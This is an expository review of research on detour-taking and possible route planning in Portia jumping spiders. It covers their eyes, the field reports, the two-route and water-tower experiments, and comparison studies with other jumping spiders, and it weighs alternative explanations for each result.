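# Detour planning and foresight in Portia jumping spiders

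## Portia, its eyes, its prey and the detours seen in the wild

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders (family Salticidae) that live in Africa, Asia and Australia and hunt other spiders. Biologists know them chiefly for the detours they take to reach their prey. A *Portia* that sees another spider out of reach will often stand and look over its surroundings, then walk off along an indirect route, lose sight of the prey on the way, and arrive at a spot from which it can attack. Since the early 1990s, Robert Jackson of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and a succession of colleagues have been trying to find out how the spider does this. It may work out the route before it leaves, or it may follow some simpler rule, step by step, that happens to produce the same path.

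Jackson first saw such a detour in the wild when a *Portia* came upon an orb-weaver, a spider that builds wheel-shaped webs. This orb-weaver defends itself by shaking its web so hard that an intruding jumping spider falls to the forest floor. In Bioneers' *Spiders are much smarter than you think*, Fiona Cross, who has worked with Jackson on many of the later experiments, says the *Portia* went round the tree trunk to a point above the orb-weaver, lowered itself on a line of silk, and swung inwards to grab the other spider without touching its web. In 1992 Jackson published a paper on how web-invading jumping spiders deal with one tropical orb-weaver, *Argiope appensa*. A year later he and Stimson Wilcox published five pages of observations on detours by *Portia fimbriata*, the Australian species, in Queensland.

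Some of those detours were more than a metre long, according to Tarsitano and Jackson (1997) in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes that do and do not lead to prey*. An adult female *P. fimbriata* is 8 to 10 millimetres long, so that is at least a hundred body lengths of walking and climbing. In some hunts the spider first moved away from the prey, and in some it "appeared to choose" between routes that led to the prey and routes that did not.

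The word "appeared" is needed because an observer in the forest cannot control what the spider sees. A tree trunk that seems to block the view of a web from the ground may not block it from a bump on the bark halfway round, and a spider that catches sight of its prey every few centimetres does not need to remember where the prey is. Jumping spiders can also detect prey by chemical cues, and *P. fimbriata* leaves its own cues on its trailing silk, so a spider in the field might be following a scent or its own earlier path.

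The field reports don't count failed hunts alongside successful ones, so they can't rule out that some detours succeeded by chance. If most spiders that turned away from a dangerous web were to wander off, but one in twenty happened to reach a good position overhead, see the prey again and drop on it, that hunt would look just as clever as a planned one, and it is the one an observer would remember. An observer also can't know the history of a wild adult, which may have met the same kind of orb-weaver before and learned from a fall.

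The observations show that *Portia* takes detours in the wild as well as in the laboratory, and that detours can benefit the spider. The *Portia* on the tree trunk got its meal while staying off a web that would have thrown it to the ground. Jackson and his colleagues also learned from these observations what to test, namely long routes, routes that start in the wrong direction, and choices between a route that leads to the prey and one that does not.

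### A hunter of dangerous prey

Jumping spiders are the largest family of spiders, with more than 6,000 species, and most of them probably eat insects that they catch without a web. *Portia* also catches prey in the open, but it builds webs too, and it enters the webs of other spiders, where its tactics include plucking the silk to manipulate the owner. It prefers spiders to insects. Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, point out that the spiders it hunts can also eat *Portia*. They suggest that this risk may have favoured hunting methods that *Portia* can adjust finely to each prey animal.

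That is a plausible evolutionary account, but it leaves the mechanism open. Natural selection could have equipped *Portia* to compare routes before leaving, or it could equally have given the spider a simple rule such as "if the web shakes, climb, then come down". Either would let the spider survive an encounter with an orb-weaver without training. Cross and colleagues state that almost none of the research on *Portia* concerns learning. Experimenters give the spider an unfamiliar problem and conclude from its success that the ability is innate. They also insist, reasonably, that an innate ability need not be inflexible.

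The genus has 17 named species. Most of what researchers know about problem-solving in *Portia* comes from five of them: *P. africana* and *P. schultzi* from East Africa, *P. labiata* and *P. occidentalis* from Asia, and *P. fimbriata* from Australia. The Philippine spiders that older papers call *P. labiata* are now called *P. occidentalis*, so papers published a few years apart can use different names for the same animals.

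It also matters which species a study observed. Hill (2022), in *Neurobiology and vision of jumping spiders*, warns that a finding about the structure or function of one jumping spider's eyes does not necessarily apply to the whole family, since vision varies a good deal within it. The same caution seems sensible for behaviour, as the 1993 field report concerns *P. fimbriata* in Queensland, and an East African species may not make detours in the same way.

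### Two kinds of eyes

Jumping spiders have the very good eyesight needed to begin a hunt from a distance, even though they are usually less than a centimetre long. *A road map of jumping spider behavior* (Nelson, 2023) explains that a single small eye cannot combine fine detail, a wide view and sensitivity to movement, because each makes different demands on the retina. Jumping spiders divide these functions among several eyes, usually eight.

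The two large eyes at the front are the principal eyes. Each is typically less than half a millimetre across and works rather like a Galilean telescope, with a lens at the front and a long tube behind it. At the far end of the tube, a pit in the retina magnifies the image. The best of these eyes can resolve an angle of about 0.04 degrees, enough to distinguish two objects 0.12 millimetres apart at a distance of 20 centimetres. The human eye can resolve about 0.007 degrees, some six times better, but it is much larger.

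The drawback is a very narrow view. The retina of a principal eye is a thin, boomerang-shaped strip that takes in only 3 to 5 degrees at a time, which at 20 centimetres is a patch between one and two centimetres wide. The spider compensates by moving the retina while the lens stays still. Muscles on the eye tube shift the retina from side to side and up and down by as much as 35 degrees, and can also rotate it. To look beyond that range, the spider has to turn its whole body. Scanning means standing in one place and turning the body so that the principal eyes rest on one part of the scene after another.

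The other six eyes, called the secondary eyes, have fixed retinas and together cover nearly the full circle around the spider. Their best-understood function is detecting motion. When they detect something moving off to one side, the spider turns to face it with its principal eyes, which then pick up its shape, colour, size and distance. Nelson compares the result to standing outdoors in dim moonlight holding a torch, with rough grey shapes all around and a small, bright, coloured patch wherever the beam points. She adds that the spider presumably has to remember what it has seen in the beam to act on it, since most of the scene is outside the beam at any moment.

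This inference from the optics may be sound, but it does not show how much the spider remembers or for how long. Hill repeats a remark, which Jackson attributes to the late Michael Land, that watching a jumping spider scan is almost like watching it think. Land worked out the structure of these eyes in the 1960s. Hill shares the impression, but he also asks readers of work on these eyes to keep observation apart from assumption. That caution is useful when a spider looks around and then sets off in a promising direction.

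*Portia* can locate and identify another spider from 30 to 40 body lengths away, according to Wilcox and Jackson, quoted in AnimalWise's *Portia, Queen of Spiders* (2011). For *P. fimbriata*, that is between 24 and 40 centimetres. A detour of more than a metre is therefore at least two and a half times the greatest distance at which the spider could have recognised its target.

A spider that turns away from its prey may still be able to see it. When the spider walks away from a web, its principal eyes point the wrong way, but some of its secondary eyes look sideways and backwards, and Nelson stresses that two of the three secondary pairs see a fair amount of detail on their own. The spider might still see a large orb-weaver on a bright web as a blob behind it. Only an apparatus that physically hides the prey can guarantee that the spider loses sight of it.

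### Detours, memory and plans

A detour is an indirect path to a target, regardless of how the animal found it. In a reversed-route detour, the first stage leads away from the prey, at more than 90 degrees from the direction of the prey.

A representation is an inner state that stands in for something and guides an animal's behaviour when the animal is not sensing the thing itself. Cross and colleagues emphasise that the animal must use this state in place of the thing. Working memory is information that an animal holds briefly and uses to guide its current behaviour. Planning is choosing a course of action before acting, using information about where the available actions lead.

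In the hunt on the tree trunk, the spider could have left the same track on the bark in any of three ways. It could have backed off from the web, roamed about and happened to see the orb-weaver again from above, which would be a detour with no memory of the prey and no plan. It could have remembered roughly where the orb-weaver was and, at each fork, taken the branch that pointed more nearly that way. This would require working memory and, on most accounts, a representation of the prey's position, but not a plan, because the spider would choose each branch only when it reached the fork. To plan the detour, the spider would have to choose the way round the trunk before leaving, and choose it because it leads to a point above the web.

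In 1979, Hill argued from experiments on other jumping spiders that their detours required no great insight. When no straight path to the prey was available, the spider headed for an object that would tend to bring it closer, such as a branch. Hill called this intermediate place a secondary objective. Tarsitano and Jackson accept that such detours are probably common in jumping spiders that live among stones and vegetation, but note that the detours in the earlier laboratory work were short and simple. A reversed-route detour is harder to explain this way because its first stage takes the spider further from the prey. The spider might still be heading for any object that seems to connect with the prey, near or far, and the field reports are not enough to tell whether it was.

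### Two detour tasks that test different things

Psychologists have set detour problems for animals for more than a century, and readers who know that research may have the wrong test in mind for *Portia*. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017) counts at least 127 studies on at least 96 species and divides the tasks by whether the animal can see the goal the whole way.

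In the older and more familiar version of the detour task, the experimenter puts food behind glass or wire mesh, so the animal can see it but has to go round the barrier to reach it. Wolfgang Köhler tried this with chimpanzees, dogs and chickens early in the twentieth century. He believed that an animal that moved away from a goal in order to reach it had first worked the problem out in its mind. But later experiments found that cats, dogs, chickens, mice and human infants generally find their way round an opaque barrier more easily than round a transparent one of nearly the same shape. Since the route is the same in both cases, the hard part must be resisting the urge to reach for visible food, not finding the way round. Researchers therefore now use the task mainly to measure impulse control.

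Animals also turn away from a goal more easily when it is further away, as chickens, toads, macaques and infants have all shown. A *Portia* in the field reports that turns away from an orb-weaver many body lengths off is therefore not necessarily showing much self-restraint. Cross and colleagues, however, see the spider's behaviour as almost the opposite of what happens at a see-through barrier, where the typical animal repeatedly tries the direct route before going round. In their own detour experiment, *Portia* did not repeatedly try to leap straight at the prey.

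In the other version, the animal sees the goal at the start but loses sight of it as it moves. Usually it must also choose between routes while the goal is hidden, and only some routes lead there. In one such task, octopuses saw a reward, then entered an opaque corridor with two exits, one of which led to the reward. They succeeded in about 75% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Kabadayi and colleagues consider this version better suited to studying working memory and route planning, and they include the jumping-spider experiments in it. In those experiments, the spider sees a distant target on a pole, cannot jump to it, and must walk one of two roundabout routes with the target out of view.

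Success on a task of this kind still does not prove that an animal has a representation, let alone a plan. Kabadayi and colleagues describe a robot version of an experiment on chicks. The chicks had seen a goal through a barrier and then had to turn away and pick one of four compartments, two of which led to it. Of 24 robots, 22 picked a correct compartment, about the same rate as the chicks, although the robots had no built-in map and no internal record of where the goal was. They explored, guided by feedback from their sensors and the layout of the box. As the reviewers say, this is not evidence of how the chicks solved the task. It does show that the task can be solved without a representation, so the apparatus and what the animal does before it chooses matter as much as the score.

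Most detour studies also give each animal the same problem several times. Several of those studies found that animals improved from trial to trial, so a high score may reflect practice with one particular box. Rats at an unfamiliar junction pause and look back and forth between the paths before choosing one, but they stop doing this after repeated trials. Kabadayi and colleagues therefore advise against repeated trials in studies that look for deliberation. Tarsitano and Jackson had already avoided them. Their spiders were raised in the laboratory, had never met a detour problem, and each contributed one completed test.

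## Experiments in which only one of two routes leads to the prey

In 1994, Tarsitano and Jackson published the first controlled test of whether a jumping spider will begin a hunt by walking away from its prey. They set reversed-route detours for *P. fimbriata* and for *Trite planiceps*, a New Zealand jumping spider that hunts insects in the open. Both species completed the detours, but *T. planiceps* depended much more on seeing the prey move.

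So the ability to turn away from prey isn't confined to spiders that raid webs. The difference in response to prey movement probably reflects diet. Insects in the open tend to move about, but a spider in its web can sit still for hours, so a hunter of web spiders would miss many of them if it ignored motionless prey.

In the 1994 experiment, the spiders could look at the prey again on the way. When *P. fimbriata* reached the top of the first pole, it almost always turned to face the lure, a dead, preserved prey animal used in place of a live one. Tarsitano and Jackson interpreted this turn as a check that the prey was still there. A spider that can check halfway does not need to have planned much of its route before setting out. The experiment also tested only whether spiders could complete such a detour, which a spider that climbs whatever it meets will sometimes do. In their next experiment,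 published in 1997, Tarsitano and Jackson offered two routes, only one of which led to the lure, and hid the lure for most of the walk.

### Two bent rods and a hidden lure

The new apparatus had a wooden base one metre square, with a cylinder 25 centimetres high in the middle. Two aluminium rods rose from the base around the cylinder, each bent into a path that went up a 15-centimetre pole, along two horizontal stretches, up a second pole, along again, and down to an opaque plastic dish. Before each test, the experimenters picked one dish at random and hung a lure in it, a dead orb-weaver about the size of the test spider.

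The lure hung 10 millimetres above the bottom of the dish, which had a rim 20 millimetres high. The top of the cylinder was a little higher than the dishes, so the spider could see the lure over the rim from there. The rim blocked the spider's view from the floor and the lower part of either rod. The spider could see the lure again only when it climbed the second pole of the correct route. A hidden magnetic coil jiggled the lure every five seconds until the spider turned towards it.

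Each spider started in a small pit on top of the cylinder. It climbed out, scanned its surroundings, walked down and set off across the base. Tarsitano and Jackson scored its choice when it first touched one of the two poles that led up to the paths.

On a forward route, the first pole stood less than 90 degrees from the direction of the lure, so a spider walking roughly towards the lure would also approach the pole. On a reversed route, the pole stood on the far side of the cylinder. On some routes, called crossovers, the spider also had to walk past the wrong pole before reaching the right one. The experimenters combined these features into three pairs of routes and built each pair in two mirror-image versions, or sub-procedures. The lure could be at either end, which made 12 set-ups.

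| Pair of routes | Length from first pole to dish | Did the lure's position affect the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Two forward routes, one a crossover | 87 cm each | Yes, in both mirror versions |
| One forward route and one reversed | 86 cm forward, 114 cm reversed | Yes in one version, no significant effect in the other |
| Two reversed routes, one a crossover | 140 cm for the crossover, 125 cm for the other | Yes, in both mirror versions |

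The longest route was therefore at least 140 times the spider's length, not counting the climb down the cylinder and the walk across the base. This is similar in scale to the detours in the Queensland forest.

Placing the lure at random guards against a preference for one side, which could distort the results of any two-choice experiment. If nine spiders in ten went to the left-hand pole wherever the lure was, they would seem to plan well when the lure was on the left and badly when it was on the right. Tarsitano and Jackson therefore compared the two cases within each sub-procedure to see whether moving the lure changed which pole the spiders touched. It did in five of the six sub-procedures. In most of the tests where a spider touched a pole, it touched the correct one.

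Several simple rules would also fail to get a spider through all three pairs. Heading for the pole closer to the lure's direction would fail on the reversed route of the second pair, and heading away from the lure would fail on that pair's forward route. Climbing the first pole it came to would fail on the crossovers, and always circling clockwise would fail in half of the mirror versions.

Tarsitano and Jackson went further and suggested that the spider uses no simple rule, because they found no link between the type of route and the number of spiders that failed to choose. But this finding may not rule out all simple rules. A spider that looked back along the rod from the lure and then walked to wherever the rod met the ground would be following one simple rule, and it would succeed in all 12 set-ups.

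 The experiment cannot exclude a rule of that kind, and Tarsitano turned next to what the spiders look at while they scan.

Only one sub-procedure gave no significant result. It was a mirror image of one that gave a significant result, with the same lengths and angles, so the difficulty of the route can't explain the failure. Very few spiders touched either pole when the lure was at the end of the reversed route, which left too few choices to analyse. Tarsitano and Jackson say they don't know why so few did.

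### Spiders that chose neither route

The experimenters tested 624 spiders, and even at the best time of day, fewer than half touched a pole. Of the spiders that chose neither route, 85% wandered around the base and then walked off it. The preference for the correct route therefore applies only to the minority that chose one.

Spiders often chose a pole in the early morning and again around four in the afternoon, but hardly ever in the middle of the day, which roughly matches their activity in the wild. Tarsitano and Jackson had not foreseen this, so they afterwards removed the hour with the lowest rate of choosing, tested whether the remaining hours still differed, and repeated the process until they did not. This removed every test between 11 in the morning and 3 in the afternoon.

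Removing the midday spiders from the data seems harmless, although removing data after seeing the results is usually a reason for suspicion. Only 5 of the 64 midday spiders had touched a pole, and putting them back does not change which results are significant. The experimenters also removed hours according to whether spiders made a choice, regardless of whether the choice was correct.

The share of spiders that chose a route varied widely between the 12 set-ups, but among those that chose, the share that chose correctly did not vary significantly. Tarsitano and Jackson suggest that *P. fimbriata* attempts a detour only when it can make out the correct route with enough confidence. That would be a remarkable ability, since the spider would in effect be judging how well it had understood the scene. But when few spiders choose, a statistical test could easily miss a real difference in accuracy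 between set-ups. A spider might also fail to set off simply because it never traced a path from the lure to the ground.

### Giving up where neither route shows the prey

Of the spiders that chose the correct pole, 44% reached the dish and attacked the lure. Another 21% reached the dish but did not attack, perhaps because the lure looked or smelled wrong from close up. The other 35% gave up before they reached the dish, either by turning back or by leaping off the rod. Losses along the correct route were fairly even from one stage to the next, as if the spiders gradually lost their way or their interest.

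Spiders were more likely to give up on the wrong route, and they tended to do so early. Almost half of the spiders on that route gave up at the top of the first pole, nearly five times as many as at any other point. This is puzzling because the lure was invisible from the top of the first pole on both routes, yet spiders on the correct route usually carried on. The difference between the routes remained highly significant when Tarsitano and Jackson counted only the parts where the lure was out of sight.

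They concluded that the spider can apparently tell from the top of the pole whether it has taken the correct route, and that nobody knows how. It might remember roughly where the lure was and see from the new height that the rod ahead leads to a different dish. This would require more memory than choosing a pole does. Another possible cue is the human hair that held up the lure. Most of it hung above the rim of the dish, where a spider on the pole might have had a clear view of it, but a hair is probably too thin for even the principal eyes to pick out from that far away.

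Spiders might also give up more often on the wrong route without knowing that it is wrong. In a hypothetical group of 100 spiders that touch a pole, 70 have worked out where to go and touch the correct one, while the other 30 are wandering and touch each pole equally often. All 15 spiders on the wrong route are then wanderers, compared with 15 of the 85 on the correct route. If wanderers tend to climb a pole, look around at the top and come down again, a far larger share of the spiders on the wrong route will give up.

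Real spiders won't divide so neatly, but some mixture of this kind seems likely because so many of them wandered around the base. The wandering explanation would be much weaker if spiders that walked straight to the wrong pole also gave up at the top. Tarsitano and Jackson recorded whether each spider walked directly to its pole, but the published giving-up figures do not separate the direct walkers from the rest.

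### A tower surrounded by water

Jackson and Fiona Cross later wanted to know whether other spider-eating jumping spiders could solve the same kind of problem. The other species ignored the walkways that *Portia* used, according to *Jumping Spiders Can Think Ahead, Plan Detours* (Greshko, 2016), a news report based partly on an interview with Cross. The researchers solved this by using water, which these spiders avoid.

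Cross and Jackson (2016), in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, put each spider on top of a tower that stood on a platform in a shallow pan of water. From the tower the spider could see two boxes, both too far away to reach by leaping. One held four lures made from *Oecobius amboseli*, a small spider that *P. africana* often eats in the wild, and the other held four pieces of green leaf. A separate roundabout walkway led from the platform to each box. To reach the prey without getting wet, the spider had to climb down, cross the platform and take the correct walkway. In some trials it had to pass the wrong walkway first.

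Once the spider had started down the tower, the experimenters emptied both boxes. This was a stronger precaution than relying on the rim of a dish to hide the prey, because the spider could not see the prey again even if it climbed a bump in the apparatus or glimpsed the boxes behind it with its secondary eyes. Anything that guided a spider to the correct walkway had to come from what it had seen at the top of the tower.

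Published accounts disagree about how many species took part. Cross and Jackson's abstract gives 15 and reports that each chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the wrong one. Greshko gives 14. Three years later, Cross and Jackson, in *Portia’s capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, described the same experiment as covering "another five" *Portia* species and nine species from other genera, which also makes 14. They had just mentioned *P. fimbriata*, so the numbers would agree if they tested that species again in 2016 but left it out of the later count. The figure of 15 is safer to use because it comes from the original publication.

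The size of the effect is less certain. Cross and colleagues report in their 2020 review that 251 spiders chose the correct path and 15 chose the wrong one, a success rate of 94%, where guessing would have produced about 133 correct choices. But they do not break the total down by species. They call the test spider *Portia* throughout, which suggests that the total might cover only that genus, but the experiment they cite also included nine species from outside it. If the total covers all 15 species, it comes to about 18 spiders each, which is enough for a significant result in every species at that success rate. The numbers are therefore consistent with either reading, and 94% should not be taken as the figure for any particular species.

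### Smell, trails, practice and the experimenter

In 1997, Tarsitano and Jackson soaked each dead orb-weaver used as a lure in alcohol for an hour and then sprayed it with adhesive, partly to remove its smell. Some smell may have remained, but on a reversed route, a smell coming straight from the lure would have drawn the spider away from the correct pole. Smell is more likely to explain why spiders persisted or gave up once on a rod than which rod they chose.

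The experimenters wiped the apparatus with acetone between tests to remove silk and scent left by earlier spiders. In the 2019 experiment, which used a similar tower and pan, Cross and Jackson cleaned the glass with ethanol and distilled water and changed the water in the pan after every trial. In the two-route tests, any remaining trail would have led to the wrong route about as often as the right one, because the experimenters placed the prey at random.

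Practice with this kind of problem cannot explain the results either. The 1997 spiders were new to detours, and each completed only one test, so none could learn where a rod led and then use that knowledge. A few started more than once, because the experimenters tried again if a spider stayed in its pit for half an hour or left the cylinder without scanning. The spiders in the water experiment also had one trial each and no earlier experience of the apparatus.

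Hunger could have affected how many spiders took part. Tarsitano and Jackson gave their spiders no food for ten days before the test, offered each a live spider afterwards, and kept only the results from those that stalked it. This excluded spiders uninterested in hunting, and it should not favour either pole.

The experimenters could also have distracted the spiders. Cross told Greshko that experimenters have to hide because the spiders are attracted to blinking. Emptying the boxes while the spider climbed down must also have caused some movement, but the experimenters emptied both boxes, and a spider drawn to the movement would have gone towards the boxes rather than back across the platform to the start of a walkway.

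### What counted as a valid trial

The water experiments had strict entry conditions, which Cross and Jackson set out in full in 2019 and say corresponded to those of 2016. The spider had to leave its pit within 10 minutes and then stay on top of the tower for between 10 minutes and an hour. While there, it had to point its principal eyes at the important parts of the scene, including each segment of the walkway, for at least four minutes in total. After leaving the top, it had five minutes to reach the platform, and it could not leap there.

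The spider then had to approach its chosen path directly. The trial did not count if the spider went more than 20 millimetres past the start of a walkway and doubled back, or if it faced 45 degrees or more away from its destination for over a minute. Cross and Jackson set these rules to limit the spider's chances of changing its plan on the platform, and to exclude spiders that reached a walkway by accident.

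These aims are sensible, but the conditions limit what the results can show. A trial counted as valid only if the spider looked for a long time and then walked straight to a path. The directness of the walk therefore isn't evidence that the spider was carrying out a plan, because the experimenters excluded spiders that did anything else. The 94% success rate also applies only to attentive spiders that walked directly, and hungry spiders in general may do worse.

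This objection is weaker against the difference between correct and wrong choices, because the same conditions applied to both walkways. The conditions could still have inflated the difference if spiders heading for the wrong walkway were more likely to hesitate and turn round, since they would then have removed more mistakes than successes. In 2019, fewer than 20% of trials failed the conditions. If the same was true in 2016, the 266 valid choices came from at most about 332 spiders. Even if every excluded spider had been about to choose wrongly, roughly three-quarters of all the spiders would still have chosen correctly. This is only a rough check, because the 2019 experiment used a single species and a single walkway, and some of the species tested in 2016 may have failed the conditions more often.

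The 1997 experiment had looser rules. A spider had to scan before it left the cylinder, but it could then wander freely, and its first touch on a pole still counted. Even so, the spiders preferred the correct route. The two experiments have different weaknesses, which are unlikely to have produced the same preference in both.

### How much the spider has to remember

If a spider on the tower has worked out which walkway leads to the prey, it then needs to remember only where that walkway begins. It can forget the position of the prey, the number of corners and the direction of each segment, because the walkway has no forks. Cross and Jackson describe something very similar in their 2019 experiment, where the spiders seem to have simply followed the walkway once they reached its beginning.

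The memory also need not last long, because a trial was valid only if the spider got from the top of the tower to the platform within five minutes. The spider might make the task easier by climbing down the side of the tower that faces the correct walkway, so that the start of the path is straight ahead when it reaches the bottom. The trials in which it had to walk past the wrong walkway are harder to explain this way, since it had to ignore a closer path.

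A spider on the tower that chooses a walkway because of where it leads is planning, even if the plan is only a single place to go. Greshko attributes much more to the spiders when he writes that they must have an abstract sense of the food's location and a working plan for the walkways. In Hill's terms, the start of the walkway could be a secondary objective, which the spider picks by looking at how the path connects with the prey and remembers once the prey is out of sight.

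The only hint that the spiders remembered more than where the correct walkway began comes from those that took the wrong one. Cross told Greshko that spiders on the wrong path often paused, and Cross took this to mean that the path had not matched their expectations. A spider that remembered only the start of a walkway would have no obvious reason to stop halfway along it. But Greshko gives no figures for pauses on the wrong path or on the correct one, which also led to an empty box. A better test would be a walkway that forked after the prey was out of sight. A spider could still choose correctly at the fork if it remembered the prey's position or the rest of the route, but it would have to guess if it remembered only where to begin.

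## Experiments on whether a detour is needed and which route or prey is preferred

In the two-route experiments, only one path led to the prey. In the forest, *Portia* often seems to have a choice between a direct path and a detour that would both reach the prey. Cross and Jackson call this the most basic decision in the field observations, and in 2019 they tested whether *P. africana* takes a detour only when it has to.

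### With and without a causeway

The test spiders were juveniles 4 millimetres long, and each began on a tower in a pan of water, much as in 2016. A box across the water held either nine lures made from *Oecobius amboseli* or nine round pieces of dead brown leaf of about the same size. The spider could see into the box from the top of the tower, but once it climbed down, a wall hid the contents. A single walkway led round to the box in three segments totalling 31.5 centimetres, nearly 80 times the spider's length. The walkway began halfway along the right-hand side of the platform under the tower, so the spider had to move away from the box to reach it.

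In some trials a causeway also ran straight from the front of the platform towards the box. In the others, the front faced only water. A low wall at the back gave the spider a dry way out of the apparatus. Cross and Jackson recorded whether the spider went to the front edge, the start of the walkway or the exit wall. With prey in the box, they continued until 60 spiders had chosen either the front or the walkway in trials with the causeway, and another 60 had done so in trials without it.

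| In the box | Causeway | Went to the front | Went to the walkway | Went to the exit wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey | Present | 49 (41 crossed) | 11 (2 finished) | 9 |
| Prey | Absent | 22 | 38 (12 finished) | 12 |
| Leaves | Present | 15 (13 crossed) | 0 | 9 |
| Leaves | Absent | 4 | 0 | 21 |

When the causeway was missing, the number of spiders choosing the walkway rose from 11 of 60 to 38 of 60, a change very unlikely to be due to chance. None of the 49 spiders that saw leaves took the walkway.

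*P. africana* responded both when the causeway was removed and when the prey was replaced with leaves. Removing the causeway changed the layout, but the remaining dry path still led to the prey. Replacing the prey with leaves changed the value of the outcome without altering the paths.

Portia may respond to prey without weighing up what each path would bring. The sight of prey may simply put a spider in a hunting mood, in which it will try any available path, while a spider that has seen only leaves looks for a way out. The spiders that had seen only leaves did behave as if they were leaving, as most went to the front when there was a causeway and most went to the exit wall when there wasn't. Cross and Jackson conclude that these spiders treated the causeway as another exit.

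Crossing the causeway is poor evidence of hunting, because 13 of the 15 leaf spiders that went to the front crossed it, about the same proportion as among the spiders that had seen prey. Choosing the walkway is better evidence, because only spiders that had seen prey did so.

### The missing causeway and the unfinished walkway

Without a causeway, 38 of the 60 spiders took the walkway, but 22 still went to the front, where only water separated them from the box. Cross and Jackson point out that significantly more took the walkway, but the margin is narrow, and coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in twenty. The comparison between the two layouts is much more convincing than the majority within this one.

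Some of the 22 may not have noticed the gap. The water was almost level with the top of the platform, so a missing causeway may have been hard to see from the tower. Others may have gone to the edge for a closer look. The tower stood only 10 millimetres from the front edge, and Cross and Jackson counted a spider as having chosen the front as soon as it stepped there, even if it would have inspected the water and then turned to the walkway. Some spiders may also have been drawn forward by the direction of the prey. Of all the spiders that faced open water, 31% went to the front after seeing prey and 16% after seeing leaves. This difference is consistent with an attraction towards prey, but only 25 of these spiders had seen leaves, so it could be due to chance.

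Only 12 of the 38 spiders that chose the walkway when they needed it reached the far end. The rules were strict: a spider had to arrive within 45 minutes and could not go back to an earlier segment for more than 30 seconds. Cross and Jackson do not say how many of the other 26 turned back and how many ran out of time. In the 1997 experiment, 65% of the *P. fimbriata* that chose the correct pole reached the dish, but they could see the lure again from the second pole, whereas the *P. africana* on the walkway could see only the wall.

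Cross and Jackson found no significant difference in completion between spiders that needed the walkway and spiders that took it even though the causeway was there. They infer from this that the spiders simply followed the walkway once they had reached it. But one group had only 11 spiders, so the test had little chance of detecting a difference. "Simply followed" is also an odd description when two-thirds of the spiders did not finish. Those spiders may have made a plan on the tower and then lost the memory of it or the motivation to finish.

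A simple rule would produce most of the results in the table. After seeing prey, the spider walks towards it if there is dry ground that way, and if there is water, it takes any other dry strip leading off the platform. In this apparatus the only other strip was the walkway, so a spider using the rule would not have to trace where the walkway went. It would not have to remember whether there had been a causeway either, because it could see that from the platform. The requirement of a direct approach limited how much a spider could reconsider on the ground, but it left plenty of time to look at the water.

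A rule of taking any dry walkway cannot explain the 2016 experiment, in which both walkways were dry and only one led to prey, because a spider following it would have chosen wrongly about half the time. The 2019 results therefore add to the evidence for planning only if the spiders used the same ability in both experiments. Cross and Jackson could test this by cutting a gap in the walkway where a spider can see it from the tower but not from the platform. A spider that traces the path should then avoid the walkway, while a spider that follows the rule should still set out along it.

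### Two short routes and two long ones

In *Distance assessment of detours by jumping spiders*, Aguilar-Argüello, Gerhard and Nelson (2019) gave two New Zealand species a choice between a long detour and a short one, which neither of these earlier experiments had offered, and tested them with and without prey. *Trite planiceps*, the insect hunter that completed reversed-route detours in 1994, lives among the upright leaves of flax. *Marpissa marina* lives on fairly flat, rocky shores.

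Each spider started on a central post with four small platforms around it, all at the same height and 17 centimetres away. A raised track led up to each platform. Two tracks were 25 centimetres long and two were 55. One short track and one long track each ended at a dead housefly on a wire that jiggled while the spider faced it. The other two platforms had a wire with no fly. Once the spider left the post, it could no longer see the flies. The experimenters expected it to prefer the short track with a fly.

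| Track chosen | *Trite* (53 spiders) | *Marpissa* (63 spiders) |
|---|---|---|
| Short, with fly | 24 | 15 |
| Short, without fly | 20 | 15 |
| Long, with fly | 7 | 21 |
| Long, without fly | 2 | 12 |

*Trite* showed a clear preference for the short tracks, with 44 of the 53 spiders choosing one, but no significant preference for tracks with flies. *Marpissa* showed no significant preference for track length or for flies. In both species, just under 60% of the spiders chose a track with a fly. Even for the combined total of 67 out of 116, random choice would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

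*Trite* responded to the layout, but there was no evidence in this experiment that it responded to the value of the outcome. Its preference for short tracks can't be explained by the nearest starting point, because all four tracks began at the same distance from the post. It may have preferred a fairly direct way up to a platform, regardless of what was on it. That preference would serve a spider well in vegetation, where climbing to a good lookout is often useful in itself.

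Aguilar-Argüello and colleagues think the task was too demanding. They think the spiders probably saw the flies, since jumping spiders see accurately at that distance and *Trite* has completed 125-centimetre detours when a moving lure stayed in view. They looked for three signs that a spider was following a choice it had made on the post: it faced one of the platforms just before leaving, took the track to that platform, and turned towards the platform on the way. Only 12 *Trite* and 3 *Marpissa* showed all three. Every *Trite* finished its track, but only 25 of the 63 *Marpissa* did.

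These results are not directly comparable with the 94% success rate in the 2016 water experiment, so the difference is weak evidence that *Portia* and its relatives are much more capable. The 94% covers only attentive spiders that walked directly to a path. Aguilar-Argüello and colleagues set no minimum scanning time, and when a spider wandered to the edge of the arena without choosing, they tested it again the next day. Their counts therefore include choices by spiders that Cross and Jackson would have excluded, and those choices would weaken any measured preference for the flies. Their spiders were also wild-caught, with unknown histories, and had to choose among four tracks instead of two.

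### Safer, shorter and higher routes

In *Risk assessment and the use of novel shortcuts in spatial detouring tasks*, the same group (Aguilar-Argüello, Gerhard and colleagues, 2019) also compared *Trite* directly with *P. fimbriata*, using a task without prey in which both species could choose how to escape from a stressful situation. According to Vassar College's summary, *Jumping to Their Own Beat*, the spider was in the middle of a pool of water, with lines of upright wooden dowels leading to dry land. In the first experiment, some lines had wider gaps and so required longer, riskier jumps. In the second, the gaps were equal but the lines differed in length.

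*Portia* was more likely than *Trite* to take the easiest and shortest routes, but *Trite* chose a route and escaped faster. *Portia* females chose the safer lines more often, while *Portia* males and *Trite* females showed no preference. *Trite* males never took the safe line. The researchers suspected that even the wider gaps were too easy for *Trite* to count as dangerous, in which case its choices are weak evidence of how it handles risk.

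Some spiders of both species, and a larger share of the *Portia*, took a shortcut that the experimenters had not intended by jumping from one line of dowels to another. This is a new observation in jumping spiders, but it doesn't require a mental map of the pool. A spider that looks from each dowel for the next one within reach in the direction of land would sometimes cross between lines. The study shows that the spiders are sensitive to the layout and to the difficulty of getting across. It did not test whether they care what lies at the end of a route, because every line ended on dry land.

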